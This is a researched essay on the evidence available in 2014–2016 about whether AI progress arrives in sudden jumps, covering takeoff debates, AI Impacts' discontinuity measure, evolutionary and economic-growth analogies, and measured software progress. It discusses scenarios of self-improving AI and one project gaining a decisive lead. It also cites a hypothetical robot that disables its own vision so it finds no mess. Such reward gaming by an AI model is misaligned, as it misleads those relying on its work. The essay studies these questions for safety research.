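# Evidence on sudden jumps in AI progress available to safety researchers, 2014–2016

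## The two premises and how a jump in progress is measured

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including through systems far more capable than those researchers can study today. The field's first technical agendas appeared between December 2014 and the summer of 2016. In those years, machines learned to label photographs and transcribe speech about as well as people do on at least some standard tests, and a program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The people who wrote the agendas disagreed on the basic question of whether future progress in AI would come in sudden jumps or small steps.

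The disagreement affected which work seemed worth doing. If a very capable system could appear with little warning, its designers would get no practice on weaker versions and would need a theory of how to make it safe beforehand. If capability grew in small steps, researchers could find faults in existing systems and apply the fixes to later ones. Both sides cited evidence from the evolution of the human brain, the history of economic growth, sudden advances in other technologies, and the scores of AI programs. How well that evidence supported either view by the end of 2016 is a separate question from which view later proved right, since a reasonable conclusion from limited evidence can still be wrong.

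The best-known advocate of sudden change was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University at length over whether a single AI project could race past the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely and remained the idea's main critic. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related case in *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, worked at AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence on how AI is likely to develop. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book for an academic journal. Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on safety methods for machine learning and became a leading voice for gradual change. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, had to decide how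 much staff time and money to give the field, and two of its staff, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, published their findings.

### What the early agendas assumed

Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's agenda in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They gave no date for smarter-than-human machines and thought their problems worth solving whether such machines came "in ten years or in one hundred years". They said slightly more about pace, citing the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to improve its own design sets off a feedback loop. They chose research topics partly by asking which ones people could not safely leave to such a machine. They also thought somebody might learn enough to start an explosion before anyone understood how to make the result safe. None of this requires a jump to be certain, but a programme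 of pure theory, carried out long before the systems it concerns exist, makes most sense if those systems will leave little time for trial and error.

Bostrom was more explicit, classifying the "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, by how long it lasts. In his scheme, as *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014) summarised it, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but allowed that a slow one could not be ruled out, partly because the range of human intelligence is probably narrow. According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), he followed Yudkowsky in suggesting that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, a machine improving at a steady pace could cross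 the human range quickly, and the change would look sudden to people who measure ability by comparing themselves with one another.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three others, started from the AI systems of the day and said that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. It picked five problems ready for experiment and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because going round it is slower, or disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to grow in importance as AI advanced. This is a mild form of continuity, in which the faults of a strong system are recognisable in a weak one. They did not forecast how fast AI would advance, and they thought the work would help against both short-term and long-term risks.

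MIRI and the machine-learning researchers were not neatly divided over large steps in AI progress, since advice from some of those researchers left the possibility open. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, relied most on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who all co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, the agenda that leaned most on present-day systems. After many discussions with them, Karnofsky saw a "live possibility" that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar generality would be enough for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought it an open question whether AI needed a few broad insights or a very large number of narrow ones. This is a question about what economists call the lumpiness of progress,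 the extent to which the total comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones.

### Two premises and four claims

The *discontinuity premise* is the assumption that AI capability will arrive in large, sudden jumps with little warning from earlier trends. The *continuity premise* is the assumption that it will grow through many small improvements that could be predicted from earlier trends. Neither premise specifies when human-level AI will arrive. Someone could expect it within fifteen years through steady improvement, or in a century through a single jump. Continuous progress can also be fast, since a quantity that doubles every year follows its trend and grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

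In January 2015 Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, listed the usual reasons for expecting a jump. Software seems open to groundbreaking insights. A new algorithm needs no factories before people can use it. The ingredients of intelligence may be conceptually simple. And AI might take over the work of improving AI. These reasons do not all point to the same event, and arguments about takeoff often ran together four claims that need separate evidence:

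- *A jump on one measure.* Some record, such as the accuracy of image recognition, rises far above its past trend in one step.
- *A change of slope.* Progress shifts to a faster rate and stays there.
- *One project's large lead.* A single project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, a "local takeoff".
- *Self-improvement feedback.* Better AI speeds up the making of still better AI.

A jump in progress does not necessarily give anyone a lead. If every laboratory can copy the new method within a few months, the whole field advances together, and Hanson's doubts about local takeoff rested partly on how readily innovations spread. A lead can also grow without a jump. Suppose one project's capability doubles every year while its rivals' doubles every two years, and the rivals cannot copy it. If they start level, the project will be 32 times as capable as its rivals after ten years, even though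 both have progressed steadily. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page written after this period, AI Impacts held that a decisive advantage for one party arguably does require some large discontinuity. That is reasonable where copying is easy, since rivals have time to catch up with a lead that grows slowly. But even if a jump is necessary for such an advantage, it may not be sufficient.

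Feedback is the claim people most often mistake for a jump. Bostrom put it in the form of an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both are constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. After what Bostrom called the "crossover", the system supplies most of the effort itself. If optimization power then rises in proportion to intelligence, constant recalcitrance produces exponential growth with a steady doubling time. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear again. None of these curves has a break. AI Impacts observed that a feedback loop is "not strictly" a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than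 the last, though fast enough growth would look much like one to people living through it. Jumps can also happen without feedback, as when the first nuclear weapons were far more powerful than earlier explosives.

The equation is true by definition, so its predictions depend on the values put into it, and there was little evidence for those values. Grace reconstructed Bostrom's argument in ten steps and did not think it held. She thought the most disputed step was the claim that heavy effort before the crossover would either produce explosive growth on its own or bring the crossover close. To show how far an ordinary organisation is from the crossover, she imagined Google making its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working time searching, this saves 0.05 percent of that time, and the next round of improvements comes 1.0005 times as fast.

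Grace also looked at renewable energy. Public funding rose steeply around 1980 and then fell, but she saw surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of technical progress. Brundage cited this as a reason to doubt the intelligence explosion, but it is a single case that Grace had examined only briefly, and funding is a rough measure of effort. Brundage also quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI research might one day meet a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would then rise just as the feedback began.

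Bostrom's three classes are defined by calendar time, counted from when AI reaches human level, which makes them hard to apply to the evidence of 2012 to 2016. The records available in 2016 all came from systems far below that level in general ability. A jump in those records would support the discontinuity premise but would be little direct evidence of how long a takeoff would last. The terms have also shifted in meaning since then. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes a slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. It attributes to Christiano the view that a slow takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. Two people could therefore agree on how long the change would take and still call it by different names.

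### Counting progress in years

To compare a jump in explosives with a jump in chess one needs a common unit. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses time. A discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what one would have expected from extending the past trend, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. For a trend that rises in a straight line:

Size in years = (new record − last record) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the last record

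In an example from AI Impacts, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, so this one is moderate.

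Because the formula subtracts the elapsed years, a record that stayed at 600 for a century and then rose to 800 in one step would have a jump of size zero. The step would be just as tall on a graph, but it would only bring the record back to the past trend. AI Impacts also sets aside the first entry on any measure. When the number of scooters of some brand goes from zero to one, for example, the past rate is zero, so the formula gives an infinite but unimportant jump.

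The harder part is deciding the past rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes the practice as of December 2019, leaves much of this to the researcher's judgement. The researcher treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and favours exponential when in doubt. The rate is the average between the first and last points of the chosen period, and is updated with each new record. Sparse or irregular data will produce apparent jumps by chance, so the researcher also judges whether each jump is a clear departure from a well-established trend, and calls it "robust" if it is. Grace was already measuring jumps in years of past progress in January 2015, but readers then could not check her figures against these later, more consistent rules.

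The choice between a linear and an exponential trend can decide whether there was a jump at all. Take a measure that stands at 100 in year 0, 200 in year 10 and 400 in year 20. One reader fits a straight line and gets 300 units in 20 years, or 15 units a year. Another sees a doubling every ten years. For an exponential trend the size of a jump is the number of doublings gained times the doubling time, less the years elapsed. Suppose the next record arrives in year 25:

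| Record in year 25 | Jump on a linear trend | Jump on an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 22 years | 5 years |
| 1,600 | 75 years | 15 years |
| 3,200 | 182 years | 25 years |

At 800, the first reader reports a moderate discontinuity and the second reports nothing above the threshold. At 3,200, the first reports a large discontinuity and the second a moderate one. With only three earlier points, it would be hard to prove that a reader who chose a straight line was wrong, though these numbers fit the doubling exactly. The two readings differ more when the jump is larger relative to its starting level. In AI Impacts' own example the difference is small. Adding 2 units a year to a base of 600 is growth of a third of a percent, and at that compound rate the climb from 600 to 800 takes about 86 years, which makes the discontinuity 81 years instead of 95. Grace noted the problem in a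 footnote. Her figure of roughly 6,000 years for nuclear weapons counts doublings of explosive power per unit of weight, and a linear trend would have given a much more extreme number.

The measure also distinguishes a jump from a change of slope. Suppose a record has risen by 2 units a year for decades, with a new entry every year, and then begins to rise by 20. The first fast year brings ten years' worth of progress in one, a discontinuity of 9 years, which falls just short of the threshold. The second gives a slightly smaller discontinuity because the average past rate has gone up a little. By the third, under the rules AI Impacts adopted, the researcher accepts the faster rate as the new trend. Progress is now permanently ten times faster, and within a decade the record reaches the level the old trend would have reached in a century, yet the measure records no discontinuity. A finding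 of "no discontinuity" is therefore compatible with a great deal of acceleration. Conversely, a record can leap 95 years ahead and then rise at 2 units a year as before, which counts as a discontinuity even though the yearly rate is unchanged afterward.

### Why the question mattered, and what people could see

Grace gave a practical reason for settling early whether AI progress will be abrupt. People can predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how far the field has to go and how fast it is moving, or by tracking how quickly machines replace workers or test scores rise. These methods are useful if AI arrives through the continuation of processes already under way. If progress is abrupt and uneven, Grace wrote, "these indicators are much less informative". A flat graph would therefore not reassure someone who accepts the discontinuity premise. This also makes the premise hard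 to test with AI data alone, which is partly why Grace turned to the history of other technologies, where the whole curve of progress is available.

Karnofsky thought extrapolating trends was often useful in forecasting but found "little to go on" for AI. The most relevant attempts estimated when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. Such computers may already have existed, but the estimates revealed very little about what AI programs would be able to do. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that rapid and unexpected improvement could amplify every other risk by leaving society less time to prepare, and that such improvement might happen if a small number of conceptual breakthroughs turned out to have very general uses.

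The main results and arguments reached the public in this order:

- **2012:** AlexNet, a deep neural network, makes an unusually large cut in the error rate at the yearly ImageNet image-recognition contest.
- **2013:** Grace publishes a survey of measured progress in six areas of software.
- **July 2014:** Hanson publishes his objection to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's new book.
- **October 2014:** Grace posts her notes on Bostrom's takeoff chapter.
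- **23 December 2014:** MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announces the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein.
- **January and February 2015:** Grace describes the first cases of abrupt technological progress on 9 January, and AI Impacts opens its page on the study on 2 February.
- **August 2015:** Brundage's review of *Superintelligence* appears online.
- **October 2015:** Muehlhauser (2015), in *What do we know about AI timelines?*, reviews the forecasts for Open Philanthropy, with updates until July 2016.
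- **Late 2015:** The best ImageNet program makes fewer errors than a trained person, and the speech system Deep Speech 2 outperforms people on three of four transcription tasks.
- **January 2016:** Google DeepMind announces that its Go program, AlphaGo, beat a professional player the previous October.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in four games out of five.
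- **April and May 2016:** Open Philanthropy staff question Hanson about sudden takeoff on 20 April, in *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), and Karnofsky sets out the organisation's views on 6 May.
- **June 2016:** Amodei and colleagues release *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- **Later in 2016:** Taylor et al. (2016) add a second MIRI agenda, this time on advanced machine-learning systems.

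## Human evolution and economic growth as evidence of sudden change

Before ImageNet and AlphaGo, the case for sudden change in AI drew mainly on two histories. Yudkowsky relied on the evolution of the human brain, and Hanson relied on the growth of the world economy. Both thought a very abrupt acceleration was possible, but they disagreed about local takeoff. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their 2008 posts. Hanson gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he understood Yudkowsky to give it more than 10 percent.

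### The argument from human origins

Yudkowsky responded in 2008 to the objection that each further gain in ability might require exponentially more effort. He argued that natural selection had exerted roughly constant pressure on the human line, and that successive improvements had not taken exponentially longer. He developed the argument more fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

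The argument from human evolution is that relatively small changes in the brain led to a large gain in ability. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and much the same gross anatomy, and the two lines separated only a few million years ago. Yet humans reached the Moon, and Yudkowsky thought no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. He attributed most of the difference to better "algorithms", the ways a brain processes information. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so humans would have taken less time to evolve if a larger brain had been enough.

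Yudkowsky compared the about 3.2 million years between the early hominid *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* with the 1.8 million years between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If returns had diminished steeply, a comparable gain should have taken far longer in the second period. He admitted that "comparable" is hard to quantify. He relied on brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires, which seemed to him to advance at a steady or moderately rising rate.

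Yudkowsky found a second sign in the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 percent instead of 20, and extra thinking brought little advantage, selection would favour keeping the energy saving, and brains would shrink. They grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. He thought this showed the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

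Yudkowsky's argument ends by comparing evolution with self-improving AI. Natural selection did not become more effective as brains improved, and *Homo erectus* did not design its successors, but a self-improving AI would use each gain to find the next. He concluded that such a system would either stall early, because it was too weak to improve itself, or accelerate sharply.

One objection is that selection for intelligence probably intensified along the way. Steady progress could then hide diminishing returns, with ever more selection behind each gain. Yudkowsky replied with two standard results from population genetics. For a mutation that raises its bearers' average number of offspring by a fraction *s*, in a population of *N*:

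Chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2*s*

Generations needed ≈ 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s*

A mutation with a 3 percent fitness advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, which takes about 768 generations. If the advantage is only 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the spread takes almost 7,700 generations. If the benefit of each new mutation had fallen very far, brains would hardly have evolved.

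This reply is good but incomplete, because the formulas limit the gain in offspring, while the argument needs a gain in ability. Yudkowsky conceded that the two gains could differ if, for example, everyone preferred to mate with whoever seemed even slightly smarter. Culture could also make them differ, because a slightly better learner can draw on everything the group already knows and so may benefit greatly from a small improvement in the brain.

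### Culture as the source of the gain

Hanson agreed that humans had overtaken the other primates, and explained this by culture. He thought the brain contains many specialised modules, and that the human ones differ only slightly from those of other primates. But the differences are enough to let people copy each other's innovations, so discoveries accumulate over generations. When Open Philanthropy staff questioned him in April 2016, he cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which attributes human dominance mainly to cultural evolution and much less to the small genetic differences. Once people could store enough knowledge and behaviour in culture, they advanced much faster than any other species.

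If that is right, comparing a chimpanzee with the Moon landing attributes the work of many people over a very long time to the individual brain. The leap also looks like a one-time event. A lineage can learn to accumulate knowledge only once, so the next improvement in brain design need not bring a similar leap.

Yudkowsky had considered this possibility in 2013. He thought communication and individual intelligence depended on each other, since chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He was also "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past", because people pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, whereas an AI might copy whole skills or run thousands of copies of its best researcher. But he acknowledged that going from no shared knowledge to a little might be worth more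 than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing, and it is hard to settle the matter from growth records alone.

Hanson made a partial concession, telling Open Philanthropy that a large and varied community of AIs might advance quickly through something like cultural evolution, though he pointed out that computers had long been able to share knowledge easily. The cultural account is therefore still consistent with humans having taken over quickly. But it weakens the inference that a better brain leads to a sudden gain in power, and it shifts the focus from the single mind to the population that shares its discoveries.

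### Economic history as a few growth modes

Hanson's own evidence for abrupt change came from economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world economic output over two million years. No output figures exist for most of that period, so the series is based on population estimates and the assumption that people lived near subsistence. In a version revised in 2000, Hanson fitted the 54 data points with three periods of exponential growth, each with its own steady doubling time.

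| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The speed-up for foraging is measured against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. The switch from foraging to farming was sharp because the two competed for the same land and labour. The date for industry is late because the transition from farming was gradual. Farming and industry helped each other, and in 2000 the world economy was still doubling only about every 15 years. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, Hanson called the long acceleration "lumpy, concentrated in big transitions".

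He then asked what another such transition would look like. If a new mode outpaced industry by the same factor as industry outpaced farming, its doubling time would be 6.3 years divided by 144, or about 16 days. His three estimates ran from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Anyone watching ordinary growth figures would have almost no warning. In an illustration where the change starts in 2041, the growth rate rises by 6 percent of its previous value that year, and by less than 0.4 percent the year before. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the whole period from two million BC to 2040.

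The forecast is much more precise than the data justify. Before 10,000 BC the series rests on two population estimates, so the steady growth of the foraging era is close to an assumption. Hanson conceded in a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, that the data on the animal, foraging and early farming eras are "pretty poor". The forecast also depends on the choice of model. A simple sum of four exponentials fitted almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, but its estimates of the next doubling time ranged from about 18 days to four years. When Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted 35-fold growth over the following century and his preferred model predicted 22-fold, compared with actual growth of 37-fold.

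Another interpretation is that growth sped up continuously, without separate modes. Hanson tested the simplest curve of this kind and it fit poorly, with an average error of 10 percent and infinite output in 2004, but other researchers had already modified such curves to allow for the recent slowdown in population growth. The dispute continued after 2016. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had modelled long-run growth thought the data were so bad that complex mathematics might add little to verbal argument. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also found it unclear how much such trends should count in making predictions. The historical record is good evidence that growth has become enormously faster, but much weaker evidence that this happened in three distinct steps.

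### Why a worldwide acceleration need not have one winner

Hanson expected the economy to speed up a hundredfold but dismissed local takeoff because of who had benefited from past transitions. Early humans displaced their rivals because useful genes do not cross between species. Farmers and industrial nations also gained a large advantage, but others could copy their methods or trade with them. He told Open Philanthropy that Europeans led in producing new knowledge during the Industrial Revolution, but their innovations spread because they needed to trade with peoples who were still better at other things. He thought the revolution's main cause was new ways for experts to communicate, such as scientific societies, rather than any one invention. He found another massive increase in growth rates plausible in principle. However, a single AI could cause it and keep the benefits only if it needed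 no one else's cooperation in any domain, which he considered very unlikely.

Yudkowsky accepted much of this reasoning. He agreed that hominids pulled away only because their genetic improvements never reached chimpanzees. He thought AI would resemble the hominid case, because people cannot install a better algorithm in their own brains and the AI systems of the time differed so much that one project could rarely use parts of another's. Hanson asked why improvements would not at least pass from one AI to another. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view, because open-source chess programs had improved faster once their makers shared code. He still expected one winner, because he thought that if returns to self-improvement were high enough, even a rival seven days behind would be too late.

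Their disagreement was therefore about how easily one AI project can copy another's advances. The histories of brains and farming show that this matters a great deal, but they cannot show how easily advances will spread between AI projects.

### How far the two histories carry over to AI

Human evolution and economic growth each provide only a tiny sample. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described human origins as a cascade, in which one improvement made the next more valuable, and said he had "a sample size of one". The sample is also biased, since nobody exists to study the planets where intelligence failed to evolve. Yudkowsky thought this bias mattered little for the last few million years of human evolution. If evolution had to pass several extremely improbable steps, the planets that succeeded should find them spread roughly evenly over their whole history, and such a short period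 is unlikely to contain one.

Hanson had two transitions within the economic record, or three counting the arrival of humans, and in 2008 he put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky complained that everyone chose a different reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the odds. Hanson picked economic transitions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil picked the steady improvement of computer chips, and an online critic picked prophecies of a new world, which had never come true. Hanson defended his choice by arguing that his concepts came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them on other cases.

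Hanson's figures raise a difficulty for the argument from brains. By his measure, farming and industry sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans had, and neither came with a comparable change in the brain. Yudkowsky answered that it had not occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. He was interested in how fast new designs appear, which economic output measures poorly. That is a fair distinction, but there is no data series for how fast new designs appear.

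Evolution has no aim, which affects the comparison with AI in two opposite ways. Selection cannot plan ahead, which is why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things, and Yudkowsky reasoned that engineers should find intelligence easier to improve than evolution did. But selection favoured ability only where it helped produce offspring. If it strongly favoured better brains only in the human line, as Yudkowsky thought likely, part of the sudden gain came from selecting for something that had seen little selection before. AI developers try to raise ability from the start, so they may leave less improvement to be made all at once.

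Whether human evolution or economic growth counts as sudden depends on the timescale. A fourfold increase in brain size over five million years is two doublings, or one every 2.5 million years. That is some 14 times as fast as the growth of the largest animal brains, though comparing one lineage with a record for all animals is rough. At 25 years to a generation, the increase took 200,000 generations, too slow for any one generation to notice. The rise of farming took millennia and that of industry took centuries, both short compared with the doubling times that preceded them. These are changes in growth rate, and they give almost no direct support to the claim of a jump on a single measure.

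The evidence is mixed on whether one project could gain a large lead. Human origins suggest that it could if rivals were unable to copy its advances, but the spread of farming and industry is evidence against a large lead when copying is merely difficult. Economic growth involves feedback, since a larger economy can support more innovation, but this usually produced steady exponential growth. Evolution provides no examples of minds redesigning themselves, so Yudkowsky had to extrapolate for that part of his case. He illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each fission triggered an average of 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes; at slightly below one, it would have levelled off. Enrico Fermi had calculated beforehand that the reactor would reach the critical point between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody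 understood intelligence well enough to make the same calculation for AI.

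## Measured progress in software: the 2013 survey of six domains

Yudkowsky treated the missing calculation as a research problem. He proposed that each side draw a curve of returns on investment in intelligence, precise enough for its supporters to name the historical observations that would refute it. MIRI then commissioned Grace, a visiting researcher there, to find out how quickly software had improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compiled records for logic solvers, game-playing programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimization software and machine learning. It was safety researchers' main source of data on AI progress when the first agendas came out a year later.

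Grace expected the records to help with several questions in the takeoff debate. If programs reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. The records might also show how large the jumps from single insights are and how much programmers gain by sharing methods, which are both disputed in the debate over local takeoff.

### Separating software from hardware

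Programs run faster on newer computers even if nobody changes the code. MIRI, announcing the report in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, therefore defined algorithmic progress as "better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware". Where the records came from different machines, Grace estimated what the hardware had contributed and subtracted it:

Software progress ≈ total progress − progress from faster hardware

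Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, can be subtracted directly because a given gap always implies the same chance of winning. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 percent, and a lead of 200 about 76 percent. Improvements in speed multiply instead of adding, so one has to compare their logarithms.

Chess shows how uncertain the hardware estimate can be. In the 1970s a programmer named Thompson played versions of the program Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra level of moves that Belle searched added about 200 points to its rating, up to a rating of 2,000, and less above that. Searching one more level takes about six times the speed, so doubling the speed would add about 77 points. The folklore figure on chess forums was 60. When one rating list changed its computers in 2008, Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the doubled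 processor speed. If speed doubles every two years, these figures imply that hardware supplied between none and nearly 40 of the 50 points that chess programs gained each year. Grace concluded that the data were consistent with hardware supplying about half of the gain, which is a reasonable middle value in a very wide range.

For Go, other researchers had run programs with increasing amounts of computation per move. In the middle of the range, each doubling added roughly 100 rating points, enough for a program to beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65 percent of the time. The gains shrank as the computation grew.

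Grace had far less information about effort. Even when one person owns a chess program, it is hard to know how many hours went into it or how many of the ideas came from other people. She assumed effort stays roughly stable over a few years, an assumption good enough for spotting jumps. But Yudkowsky wanted a curve relating gains to the effort behind them, and her data covered mainly the gains.

### Findings by domain

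| Area | Rate of progress | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 5–15% a year | Small, as the test computers changed little |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half, with wide uncertainty |
| Go | About one stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Factoring | Record grows by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
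| Mixed integer programming | Speed doubles every year | None, as the tests used fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Overall, Grace estimated that software had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of their combined contribution. She found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years.

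SAT solvers look for true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula, a task that arises in checking circuit designs, for example. Grace used results from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 rounds of an international competition. Her summary gives gains of 5–15 percent a year, but her detailed tables show somewhat more. Industrial and handcrafted problems took 19 percent less time each year, while random ones took 12 percent less at the easier end of each type and 29 percent less at the harder end. Solving times fell more for harder problems than for easy ones. On the industrial and handcrafted problems, they fell by 13 percent a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36 percent a year from 2009 to 2011, a difference Grace thought too large to be explained by the newer computers used in 2011.

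Mixed integer programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, as in scheduling a factory. The maker of one solver, CPLEX, tested versions from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 practical problems and found that speed doubled each year. The tests apparently used the same hardware, so the gains came from software. This is one of the fastest rates in the report, but Grace warned that she had noticed the field because of its rapid gains.

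In factoring, the record for the largest number factored rose from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222. But the computing time behind each record had grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from better methods.

Machine learning was the area closest to general AI, and its progress looked the least impressive. Programs that work out the grammar of a sentence reached 60–77 percent accuracy in 1989, 90 percent in 1992 and 93.2 percent in 2008. The computer scientist Ernest Davis described a similar pattern in other language tasks. A trivial rule does fairly well. For example, matching a pronoun to the most recent possible noun is right 75 to 80 percent of the time. Moderate work then brings a clear improvement, but even very large efforts after that add little. Progress in speech recognition seemed to be levelling off too, though progress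 on some vision tasks had recently sped up, most strikingly with AlexNet's victory in 2012.

Grace pointed out that whether progress is slowing depends partly on the measure. An improvement from 90 to 93.2 percent sounds small but removes about a third of the remaining errors. Grammar programs slowed down on that measure too. They removed more than half of their errors in the three years to 1992, then took another 16 years to remove about a third of the rest. The tests differed too much for an exact comparison.

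### Jumps within the smooth trends

The clearest exception to smooth progress came from the chess program Rybka. One rating list, which kept its hardware constant, shows large jumps in 2006 and 2008. Both came when a new version of Rybka took the lead, while twelve other changes in the leading program barely affected the curve. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in a single jump at the end of 2008.

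Grace concluded that the Swedish jump had two causes, a new program and new computers, and that each had produced a large gain. The association added Deep Rybka 3 to its list at the same time as it moved some programs to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. The average program gained 120 points, roughly the difference between the Swedish jump and the jumps on other lists.

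AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* later measured the jump as a four-year discontinuity and found no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. At 50 points a year, four years of progress is about 200 points, so the new computers could account for more than half of the jump. Ratings then stayed roughly flat for four years, about long enough for the old trend to catch up.

The same records cast doubt on Yudkowsky's concession to Hanson that chess programs improved faster once their makers shared code. Grace saw decades of steady progress, a jump with Deep Rybka 3 and then hardly any gain, so there was no recent acceleration for open-source code to explain. Houdini, the top program in 2013, did owe much of its strength to two open-source programs, according to its author. Sharing code may still have helped more people write strong programs without making the top rating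 rise faster.

Progress in Go was uneven in the Ing Challenge, which ran until 2000 and offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with a handicap. The handicap gave the program extra stones on the board at the start, so stronger programs needed fewer stones. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and in another period did not change for three years. Progress averaged a little under one stone a year, so the four-stone gain equaled four to five years of average progress and came three to four years early. The record was uneven partly because the rules allowed it to move only in steps of two stones.

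Both jumps are far below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts later adopted. Solving times for some individual SAT problems fell much more abruptly. The best solver took 1,805 seconds on one problem in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, more than 16,000 times faster. The researcher who compiled those times had chosen examples to illustrate fast progress, and the hardware is unknown. Even in the competitions, some problems took almost as long after two years as before, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. Averaging over many problems hides these differences, so a smooth average is weak evidence that any one ability will improve smoothly. This matters if a single ability can be dangerous.

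### How far the result could be trusted

Grace called her report "a collection of first glances" and expected some of the figures to be optimistic, because people write about fields that are improving quickly and developers work hardest on what a benchmark measures. Her sources also had reasons to select good examples. One source, which argued for government funding of scientific simulations, credited algorithms with a ten-million-fold speed-up in one kind of simulation between 1970 and 1995, and hardware with a thousandfold speed-up. In the online discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a commenter guessed that she had chosen the problems largely because their data were easy to get, "so as to start under the streetlight". AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* later repeated the 50–100 percent estimate "with low confidence".

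These biases affect the speed estimates more than the finding of smoothness. A search that favoured dramatic gains should have found more large jumps if they were common. But a field usually gets a regular competition only after people have worked on it for some time, so the sample may omit the early breakthroughs that open a field. The report supports the continuity premise for established software problems, but provides little evidence about what happens when somebody finds a new approach to intelligence in general.

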